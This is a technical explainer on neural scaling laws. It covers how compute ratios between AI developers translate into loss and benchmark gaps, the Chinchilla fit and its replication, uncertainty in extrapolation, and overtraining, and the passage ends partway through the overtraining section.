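# From compute ratios to loss gaps and benchmark gaps: what scaling laws imply about a threefold or tenfold advantage

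## The two steps from a compute ratio to a benchmark gap

A scaling law is an empirical formula that links a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers train a set of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to sizes they have not tried. For language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, the best-known scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text. Because one of their inputs is compute, the amount of arithmetic that training takes, these laws seem to offer a way to estimate how much better a developer's model should be if it is trained with three or ten times another developer's compute.

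People debating US export controls on AI chips often state the stakes as compute ratios. On 29 October 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) put the US compute advantage over China at about 9 to 1, and that of one leading US lab over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. The think tank IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports there and nobody smuggled any, but less than 4 times as much if it allowed sales of Nvidia's B30A chip. Scaling laws offer a way to estimate how much the difference between a 31-fold and a 4-fold advantage would change the gap between the two countries' models.

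Both estimates, however, cover all AI compute, including the chips that run experiments and serve customers. Parrack's own argument rests on these uses. A 3.5-fold edge might make research about 1.9 times faster at equal capability, and a country with more chips can put more AI workers into its economy. The compute ratio in a scaling law is only the training compute of one model divided by that of another.

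### Counting training compute

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them an addition or a multiplication. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explained where the six comes from. To process one token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much. Two operations plus four makes six per parameter per token.

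The estimate is rough. Kaplan and colleagues left out a term that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once, because it was small for the models they studied. They also left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study counted every parameter, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference.

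A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A rival with ten times the compute, 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, could train a model of 100 billion parameters on the same amount of text, a model of the original size on 2 trillion tokens, or something in between. These options all use the same compute, but the resulting models are not equally good. The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens produces the model that predicts text best for a given amount of compute.

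### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to assign a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Cross-entropy loss is the standard measure of how well it does this. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.05 (the numbers are invented). The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. Their average, 2.00, is the loss on those three tokens. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

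Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and treats it as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, since each determines the other. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of perplexities. If one model's loss is 0.1 nats lower than another's, it gives the correct token about 10% more probability, taking the geometric average over the text.

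A model with a lower loss can also be used to store the same text in a smaller file. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that a token to which the model gave probability p needs at least −log2(p) bits to encode for someone who has the same model, and that practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of the minimum for a long text. The three tokens above would need about 8.6 bits in total.

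Losses are hard to compare across developers because their models may use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A second model's tokenizer might split "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and the model might give the two pieces probabilities of 0.0625 and 0.8. Their product is 0.05, the same probability the first model gave the whole word. The two models predict the sentence equally well, but the second has a loss of 1.50 nats per token against the first's 2.00, because the same total is divided over four tokens instead of three. Kaplan and colleagues warned for this reason that some of their fitted constants depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning.

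Bits per byte removes the problem by dividing the total bits by the length of the original text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The words after "I" take up 22 bytes with their spaces, so both models score 8.6 / 22, or 0.39 bits per byte. For larger amounts of text, converting a loss per token to bits per byte requires only the average token length. The dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used held 96 gigabytes of text in 22.9 billion tokens, about 4.2 bytes per token, so a loss of 3 nats per token on it equals roughly 1.03 bits per byte.

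The choice of text still matters, because code, encyclopedia articles and novels are not equally predictable. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 come from a fixed held-out sample of its own codebase. Kaplan and colleagues found that their models' loss was higher on text unlike the training data, but by a roughly constant amount, so the losses on the two kinds of text improved in parallel. Two models can therefore be ranked sensibly on either kind of text, provided both are tested on the same one.

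### Step one: from compute to loss

The first step is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + k × C^(−γ)

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. If γ, the compute exponent, is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the second term by 10^(−0.1), about 0.79, however large the starting run is. The constant k sets the scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the same definition and notes that the exponent is small in many language-model experiments, so large increases in compute can reduce loss only modestly.

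E is the fitted floor, also called the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. No predictor can get its average loss on fair coin tosses below 0.69 nats per toss, and text presumably has some unpredictability of this kind too. Researchers estimate E by extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data to the level where it flattens out. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 had no such term.

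The reducible loss is whatever remains above the floor. A model with a loss of 2.0 nats and a fitted floor of 1.5 has 0.5 nats of reducible loss. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

ln(L − E) = ln k − γ ln C

which is a straight line with slope −γ. Researchers therefore plot reducible loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, and look for a line.

For two developers on the same curve, most of the unknowns cancel. If the better-resourced developer has r times the compute, its reducible loss is r^(−γ) times its rival's, and so

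loss gap = (rival's loss − E) × (1 − r^(−γ))

Neither k nor the absolute amount of compute appears in the formula for the gap. With γ = 0.1, a loss floor of 1.5 nats and a rival's loss of 2.0 nats, a tenfold advantage produces a gap of 0.103 nats and a threefold advantage produces 0.052. These inputs keep the arithmetic easy and do not come from any fit. The threefold advantage produces about half the gap of the tenfold one, rather than a third, because the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the compute ratio.

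The size of the gap depends on the floor. If the floor were 1.0 instead of 1.5, with the same exponent, the rival would have twice as much reducible loss and the gap would double. Nobody can observe the floor, and any error in estimating it produces an error in the estimated gap.

### Step two: from loss to accuracy

A gap of 0.1 nats means little to someone who wants to know whether a model can answer chemistry questions. The second step translates it into a benchmark score, usually the share of questions that the model answers correctly:

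accuracy = chance + (ceiling − chance) × sigmoid(s(L0 − L))

Chance is the score from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. The ceiling is the highest attainable score, which may be below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes. The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve. Its value is 0.02 at x = −4, 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.98 at x = 4. L0 is the loss at which a model scores halfway between chance and the ceiling, and s sets how steep the curve is.

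The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid. It is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a success rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% a logit of 1 and 88% a logit of 2. If accuracy is rescaled so that chance becomes 0 and the ceiling becomes 1, its logit is s(L0 − L), which is linear in the loss. The gap between two models in logits is therefore s times their loss gap.

Carrying on with the invented numbers, suppose a four-option benchmark has a ceiling of 100%, L0 = 1.95 and s = 10.

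| Training compute | Reducible loss (nats) | Loss (nats) | Logit of rescaled accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's | 0.500 | 2.000 | −0.50 | 53% |
| 3 times the rival's | 0.448 | 1.948 | 0.02 | 63% |
| 10 times the rival's | 0.397 | 1.897 | 0.53 | 72% |

All three models are near the steep part of this benchmark's curve. The same loss gap would change the score much less on a test where the rival already scored near the maximum or was still near chance.

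One could also skip the loss and fit accuracy directly to compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work that does this with a two-parameter law, for tasks on which models score above chance. The usual reason for predicting loss first is that accuracy is noisy and moves in jumps, while loss changes smoothly even in small models. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on cleaning web text for training, is a typical application of the two-step method. It fits both curves on models of up to about a billion parameters to predict how well a larger model trained on each dataset would perform, without having to train one on every dataset.

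Studies differ in which loss they use for L. One option is the validation loss on general text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) follows the method Meta used for its Llama 3 models and fits a separate sigmoid for each benchmark, with bits per byte on that benchmark as the input. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes the two-step method with benchmark-specific loss, so the first step also needs its own constants for each benchmark. The paper adds that the sigmoid fit is sensitive to the starting values and settings of the fitting procedure.

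### What the chain assumes

The calculation puts both developers on one curve, which assumes they use the same recipe, meaning the same architecture, comparable data and equally good training methods. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes the classical laws as holding "under controlled architectures", a condition that rival companies have no reason to meet. One fix is to use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the recipe's efficiency relative to a reference recipe. A developer with a third of its rival's compute but a recipe three times as efficient would then have the same effective compute.

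In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. (This is the same Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer.) Strictly, then, the chain from compute ratio to benchmark gap compares base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. Applying it to finished products assumes that the later training helps both sides equally.

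Even with identical recipes, the ratio of the two developers' FLOP counts determines the ratio of their reducible losses only if both divide their compute between parameters and tokens by the same rule. The rules differ if one developer aims for the lowest loss and the other trains a smaller model for longer because it will be cheaper to run.

The second step needs a benchmark that tracks loss. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), this means that the average loss must contain all the information needed to predict the score, and the relation between them must follow a logistic (sigmoid) curve. Two models with equal loss would have to score equally, however they were trained. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports something close to this for models of 14 to 600 million parameters. Some were trained on repeated text and others on paraphrases, but on every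 task the results fell on a single curve when plotted against bits per byte. Those models are tiny by current standards and came from one research project.

Finally, the fit has to hold outside the range of the data it was fitted to. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the power law a "local empirical model" because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from their trends at the upper end of a range spanning more than six orders of magnitude. They expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero, but they could not tell from their data where this would happen.

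## The Chinchilla fit and its replication: how large a loss gap compute buys

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues modeled loss as a power law in compute, with no floor. KubeDojo's *The Scaling Laws* gives their exponent as 0.050 for a developer who divides compute optimally between model size and data, and 0.057 for the raw trend at a fixed batch size. With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute multiplies the whole loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89. If a rival's model has a loss of 2.0 nats, a developer with ten times the compute would have a loss 0.22 nats lower, and one with three times the compute 0.11 nats lower. Later fits, which include a floor, imply much smaller gaps for today's large models.

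The formula that most researchers now start from comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recount. They then fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the loss that comes from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the loss that comes from its having seen too little text. E is the floor. The law takes its name from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its main conclusion, which was that a developer should scale parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models.

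### Deriving the compute exponent

The Chinchilla formula gives loss as a function of parameter count and number of training tokens, so deriving a curve of loss against compute requires working out how a developer should divide a given compute budget between the two.

With C = 6ND fixed, a model with 1% more parameters gets about 1% fewer tokens. That change lowers the first term by about α% and raises the second by about β%. The loss is at its minimum when the two effects cancel:

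α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving gives the compute-optimal model size and amount of data:

N* = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The exponent β/(α+β), usually written a, determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and ten times the compute should go into a model with 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens.

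The balance condition also fixes the ratio of the two terms, so they shrink at the same rate along the optimal path. Putting N* into A/N^α shows what that rate is:

L(C) = E + k × C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

This is the power law with a floor from the previous section, and γ is the compute exponent. γ is smaller than both α and β, and about half of either when they are similar, because each increase in compute is split between more parameters and more tokens.

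### The replication

DeepMind published the losses of its training runs only as points in figures. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI converted one figure from the paper's PDF into a vector file, then read each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale had 256 steps, which limited the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01 nats. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five that had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses.

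They fitted the formula to the remaining 240 runs by DeepMind's procedure, which minimises the Huber loss. This measure of error grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. They then used a bootstrap, refitting the formula to 4,000 random samples of 240 runs, each drawn from the same 240 with repeats allowed. They estimated each parameter's standard error from the spread of the results.

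| | DeepMind's fit | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E, nats | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Allocation exponent a | 0.454 | 0.5126 (0.02) |
| Compute exponent γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Training runs | over 400 | 240 |

The compute exponents follow from α and β. Besiroglu and colleagues list the other values, with standard errors only for their own fit. The differences between the fits are far too large to result from which 240 runs they happened to recover. A test comparing these differences with the bootstrap spread gave a p-value below 10^(−48). Most of the disagreement is in the floor and β, while A, B and α are statistically compatible.

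One cause was rounding. The DeepMind paper printed β as 0.28, although comments in its source file give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this makes the data term 13% too large, which adds about 0.04 nats to the predicted loss. The other cause was a mistake in the fitting code, which the DeepMind team confirmed. The code averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which produced such small numbers that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit.

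The early stopping also explains why DeepMind's reported uncertainty was so small. Its confidence interval for the allocation exponent was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80% interval was about 50 times as wide. DeepMind's parameters also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit implies about 20.

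A possible weakness of the refit is that it relies on losses read off a colour scale. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, largely addressed this. They used the coordinates stored in the file to decode 115 runs from a DeepMind figure that plots loss on an axis, then refitted the same formula. Their interval for the allocation exponent was about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the reported width, with a central estimate of about 0.50. They could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting each bootstrap refit from the solution they had already found.

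The compute exponent determines the loss gap, but neither interval is for that exponent. Its standard error, roughly estimated from those of α and β, is about 0.007 if the errors in the two are independent and 0.010 if they rise and fall together. The refitted compute exponent is therefore about 0.18, give or take 0.01.

### A threefold and a tenfold advantage at 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the better-resourced of two developers trains a compute-optimal model with 10^25 FLOP. Under the refit, G is 0.1196 and C/6 is 1.67 × 10^24, so the model has about 312 billion parameters and trains on 5.3 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.048 nats and its data term 0.046, so the reducible loss is 0.095 nats and the total loss is 1.912 nats.

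A rival with a tenth of the compute has 10^0.178, or 1.51, times as much reducible loss. That comes to 0.143 nats, a gap of 0.048 nats. If the rival has a third of the compute, the factor is 3^0.178, or 1.22, and the gap is 0.020 nats.

| | DeepMind's fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal model at 10^25 FLOP | 148 billion parameters, 11.2 trillion tokens | 312 billion parameters, 5.3 trillion tokens |
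| Loss at 10^25 FLOP | 1.838 | 1.912 |
| Loss at a third of that compute | 1.865 | 1.932 |
| Loss at a tenth of that compute | 1.900 | 1.960 |
| Gap from a threefold advantage | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| Gap from a tenfold advantage | 0.062 | 0.048 |
| Reducible loss removed by a threefold advantage | 16% | 18% |
| Reducible loss removed by a tenfold advantage | 30% | 34% |

With DeepMind's published, rounded parameters, the gaps would be 0.029 nats for a threefold advantage and 0.066 for a tenfold one. A tenfold advantage thus lowers loss by roughly 0.05 to 0.07 nats, and a threefold one by 0.02 to 0.03. A gap of 0.048 nats means the better model gives the correct token about 5% more probability on average. These figures apply to DeepMind's data and tokenizer and assume that both developers train compute-optimally; overtraining changes them.

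These percentages are the same at any scale, but each tenfold increase in compute leaves less reducible loss for the next one to remove. The absolute gap therefore shrinks as both developers grow, even if the ratio between them stays the same:

| Compute of the better-resourced developer | Tenfold gap, DeepMind's fit | Tenfold gap, refit | Threefold gap, DeepMind's fit | Threefold gap, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
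| 10^23 FLOP | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.046 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

A compute ratio alone therefore does not determine a loss gap. In the refit, a hundredfold lead that ends at 10^27 FLOP gives a gap of 0.053 nats, which is smaller than the gap from a tenfold lead at 10^23. The two fits also diverge as compute grows. DeepMind's fit gives a gap for a tenfold lead that is 16% larger than the refit's at 10^23 FLOP and 44% larger at 10^27.

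Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute. That is 49 times as much under the refit and 88 times as much under DeepMind's fit. A modest difference in the exponent γ therefore makes a large difference to the compute a developer needs to reach a given loss.

### Why the floor and the exponent trade off

The two fits give almost the same curve over the range where DeepMind had data, although their parameters look quite different. At 10^20 FLOP, both give a compute-optimal loss of 2.553 nats. Between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the range of DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments, their predictions never differ by more than 0.02 nats. At 10^25 FLOP they differ by 0.074 nats, which is more than the loss gap either fit predicts from a tenfold compute advantage.

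This is because a higher floor and a larger exponent roughly offset each other over a limited range. Between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, the loss falls by about a quarter of a nat. With DeepMind's floor of 1.69, reducible loss falls from 0.86 to 0.60, or 30%. With a floor of 1.82, it falls from 0.74 to 0.49, or 34%. A higher floor leaves less reducible loss, so the exponent must be larger to produce the same drop. At larger amounts of compute, the curve with the higher floor flattens sooner.

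Besiroglu and colleagues also ran the fit with the five outliers included. This raised β to 0.45, which increases the compute exponent and narrows the tenfold gap at 10^25 FLOP. Across the three fits, the floor rises from 1.69 to 1.82 to 1.89 nats, the exponent rises from 0.155 to 0.178 to 0.196, and the gap falls from about 0.062 to 0.048 to 0.040.

A pure power law, with no floor on loss, could fit early experiments well and still overstate how much extra compute reduces loss at the frontier. On the refitted curve, total loss falls with a local exponent of 0.051 at 10^20 FLOP, almost exactly the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found, but only 0.009 at 10^25 FLOP. The match at 10^20 FLOP is partly luck, since the two teams used different data and counted parameters differently.

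The coefficients A and B are even harder to estimate precisely. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated runs without noise and found that changing A or B near the best fit hardly altered the quality of the fit. This helps explain why the standard error on B in the refit is more than half of B's estimated value.

If both developers publish their losses, the gap can be found by subtraction, without a fit. Losses of 1.960 and 1.912 nats are 0.048 apart. But a statement such as "tenfold compute removes a third of the remaining loss" depends on where the fit puts the floor. For these two models, the gap is 34% of the worse model's reducible loss if the floor is 1.82, and 18% if it is 1.69.

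E is an extrapolation from the fitted runs, not a measurement of the entropy of language, which is the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. On the compute-optimal curve, the loss at 3 × 10^21 FLOP is still about 0.4 nats above the refitted floor, and five unusual runs can move that floor by 0.07 nats. Like any loss per token, E depends on the tokenizer. Zhao and Ren note that a change in the training protocol can change the floor, which could not happen if the floor were a property of the text alone. E also includes any loss that falls too slowly for the experiments to detect.

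### How errors grow with distance

*Small-Scale Experiments (2026)* calculates how an error in one measured loss affects an extrapolation. For a straight line fitted to the logarithm of loss against the logarithm of scale, every prediction is a weighted sum of the measured log losses. If a team has runs at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, the largest run has a weight of 1.9 in the forecast for 10^25 FLOP. If the loss of that run is 1% too high, the forecast is 1.9% too high, or almost 0.04 nats on a loss of 2.

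But the forecast for 10^24 FLOP is also too high, because the largest run has a weight of 1.6 in that forecast. The gap between the two forecasts changes by only about 0.3% of the loss, or 0.006 nats. An error in the small runs moves both developers' predicted losses in the same direction, so most of it cancels in the gap. This is also why the two Chinchilla fits differ by 0.074 nats on the loss at 10^25 FLOP but by only 0.014 nats on the tenfold gap.

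Errors in the curve's shape are harder to deal with. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula by the usual method to four published sets of training runs, including DeepMind's and Meta's Llama 3 runs. They searched for other parameter values that fitted the same runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted would be needed to reach a given loss.

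Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so a fit that did "at least as well" was sometimes still far from the best. To isolate the rest of the spread, Mlodozeniec and Frei built an artificial example of ten noisy runs whose true curve changed slope partway. Two fits came within 1% of the smallest possible fitting error but differed by a factor of 75 in compute. They designed the example to be difficult, with 2% noise in the losses, so it does not show that ambiguity this large is normal.

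Compute factors of this size correspond to small differences in loss because the curve is so flat. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, going from 10^24 FLOP to 14 times as much lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats. But a tenfold compute advantage at 10^25 FLOP produces a gap of the same size. A forecast that is good enough for planning a training run may therefore be too uncertain to distinguish a threefold compute lead between developers from a thirtyfold one.

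The formula may also be wrong. *Skaling (2026)* fitted it to runs that used less compute, then tested it on 112 that used more. A law that couples the size and data terms instead of adding them had an average error of 0.60%, 3.9 times smaller than the Chinchilla formula's. Near the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the Chinchilla formula's error was 3.47%, or about 0.07 nats on a loss of 2. A simple power law fitted only to runs with one fixed ratio did best there, with an error of 0.77%. A developer can't use that power law to decide how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, but it predicts the loss of the next model well if the ratio stays the same.

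Mlodozeniec and Frei describe one common form of coupled law, which raises the sum A/N^α + B/D^β to a further power. The optimal division of compute stays the same, because whatever minimises the sum also minimises any positive power of it. The compute exponent becomes αβ/(α+β) times the extra power, so a tenfold compute advantage still removes a constant fraction of the reducible loss, but the fraction is different.

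### Bias in the fixed-budget method

Many developers use IsoFLOP curves instead of fitting the full formula. They train models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets, then fit a parabola to the losses for each budget to find the best size. A line through those best sizes gives the allocation exponent. Czech and colleagues list DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations that have used the method.

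Unless α equals β, fitting a parabola to loss against model size puts the minimum slightly to one side of the true optimum, because the true curve is steeper on one side than on the other. Czech and colleagues showed this with perfect data generated from the published Chinchilla formula. When the models at each budget ranged from a sixteenth of the optimal size to sixteen times it, the estimated scale was off by 4.1%, although the exponent was right. With a range from half to twice the optimum, the scale was off by 0.3%.

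Another error arises when a team misjudges the optimal model size and trains mostly models that are too large or too small. The fitted exponent is still correct if the guess is off by the same factor at every budget. But if that factor drifts as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases the further the curve is extrapolated. Published curves from DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek show signs of this drift.

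For Llama 3, whose largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, Czech and colleagues estimate that the method recommended about 60% too many tokens. The resulting model performed like one trained optimally with 6.5% less compute, a waste of about $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million). On the refitted Chinchilla curve at 10^25 FLOP, losing 6.5% of compute raises loss by about 0.001 nats, compared with 0.020 for a threefold disadvantage. The effect is small because loss changes slowly near the optimal division of compute. Although the bias wastes money, it hardly affects a comparison between two developers whose compute differs by a factor of three or more.

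### Forecasts that worked

Developers have nonetheless predicted the losses of much larger models well. The best-known case is GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI describes fitting a power law with a floor to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and tested the forecast on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reported that the forecast was highly accurate. It did not publish the fitted constants or the absolute amount of compute, so the result supports the method but doesn't give outsiders an exponent to use.

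Delphi, a set of models from the open research project Marin, is a more informative test because its data are public. The team trained 81 models with up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP each, fitted a scaling law, and registered a forecast in advance of the final loss for a run of 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times larger. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, that run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 628 billion tokens. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss. For a loss of about 2 nats, that is an error of at most 0.004 nats, a small fraction of the loss reduction expected from even a threefold compute advantage.

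Delphi is also one of the four sets of runs in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely diverging fits. The two results are compatible because their search shows how far apart equally good fits of the five-parameter formula can be, while Marin had to get only one prediction right. Marin also kept the architecture, data mixture and tokenizer constant, and used one rule to set the learning rate and other training settings at every scale.

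*Meta Models (2026)* compared several ways of forecasting the loss of Delphi's seven large runs, three each at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and one at 10^23. Loss was averaged over the text sources in the Paloma benchmark. Marin's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average. A plain Chinchilla fit to the small runs missed by 0.149, three times the loss gap from a tenfold compute advantage at 10^25 FLOP under the refit. The best method used a general-purpose prediction model to correct the Chinchilla fit's errors, and missed by 0.009 nats on average. Its error was 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP but 0.032 at 10^23.

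*ArchSpace (2026)* reports similar success on different models. At each compute budget used for the fit, the best measured loss was within 0.5% of the fitted compute-optimal curve, and larger runs continued to follow the curve. An error of 0.5% on a loss of 2 nats is 0.01 nats, which is half the loss gap from a threefold compute advantage at 10^25 FLOP.

In all these cases a team predicted its own next model, using its own recipe. Even an accurate forecast of this kind gives no information about where another company's curve lies if that company uses a different recipe.

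## Overtrained and data-limited models: equal compute, different loss

The curve L(C) holds only for compute-optimal models. For a developer with 10^25 FLOP, the optimal model has 312 billion parameters and is trained on 5.3 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla formula predicts a higher loss if the developer instead trains 31 billion parameters on 53 trillion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the Chinchilla paper, found that at each compute budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate model size and rose for smaller and larger models.

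A developer can miss the lowest loss achievable with its compute by following a wrong scaling law. Others knowingly accept a higher loss because a smaller model is cheaper to run or because they don't have enough training text.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind's own Gopher, a 2021 model with 280 billion parameters, was too large for its compute budget. Like most large models of the time, it was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, the two used similar compute, 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, but Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

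In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, Gopher's loss is 2.000 nats and Chinchilla's is 1.974. Gopher's size term is only 0.050 nats but its data term is 0.132, because the model was large and was trained on too little text. A compute-optimal model could have reached Gopher's loss with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what Gopher used.

Gopher's balance of parameters and training tokens followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute on a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error in this advice to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured some losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. A shorter run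 with its own complete schedule would have reached a lower loss, so Kaplan and colleagues underestimated what a model can learn from less data. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, too small to show a slight curve in the trend.

The error wasted more compute as models grew. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares how much compute developers need to reach the same loss under each law. Switching to Chinchilla's allocation was equivalent to having 1.75 times as much compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and 4 times as much for one the size of Google's PaLM. At PaLM's scale, a developer who followed the old law therefore needed four times the compute of a rival who followed the new one to reach the same loss.

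### Overtraining for cheaper inference

Today developers more often leave the optimum on purpose. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with a fifth of the parameters costs about a fifth as much to run. If millions of people will use the model, the saving can outweigh a somewhat higher loss.

The case for overtraining is stronger if the model will attempt each problem many times. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the model most likely to produce at least one correct answer on fixed training and inference budgets. They set the inference budget at 140 billion FLOP per token, enough for one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model or 70 attempts by a 1-billion-parameter model. Using 106 trained models and eight tasks, they fitted one law to a loss and another to accuracy. Both laws predicted that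 the best model would be far smaller, and trained on far more tokens, than Chinchilla's rule suggests. They then trained overtrained models, which beat the Chinchilla-optimal ones under a range of inference budgets. However, all of their models had fewer than a billion parameters, while the forecasts extend to 10^25 FLOP.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, studied how overtraining changes the loss curve. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, using between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. They took 20 tokens per parameter as roughly compute-optimal. For each ratio from 20 upwards, they plotted reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes. The lines were nearly parallel, so overtraining raised the loss at a given amount of compute but hardly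 changed the slope, which is the compute exponent.

If α and β are equal, the Chinchilla formula implies exactly this pattern. Write M for the number of tokens per parameter. Then N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6), and substituting them gives

L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η), with η = α/2

M affects only the expression in brackets, which sets the height of the line. So a tenfold compute lead removes the same share of reducible loss whether both developers train on 20 tokens per parameter or both train on 400.

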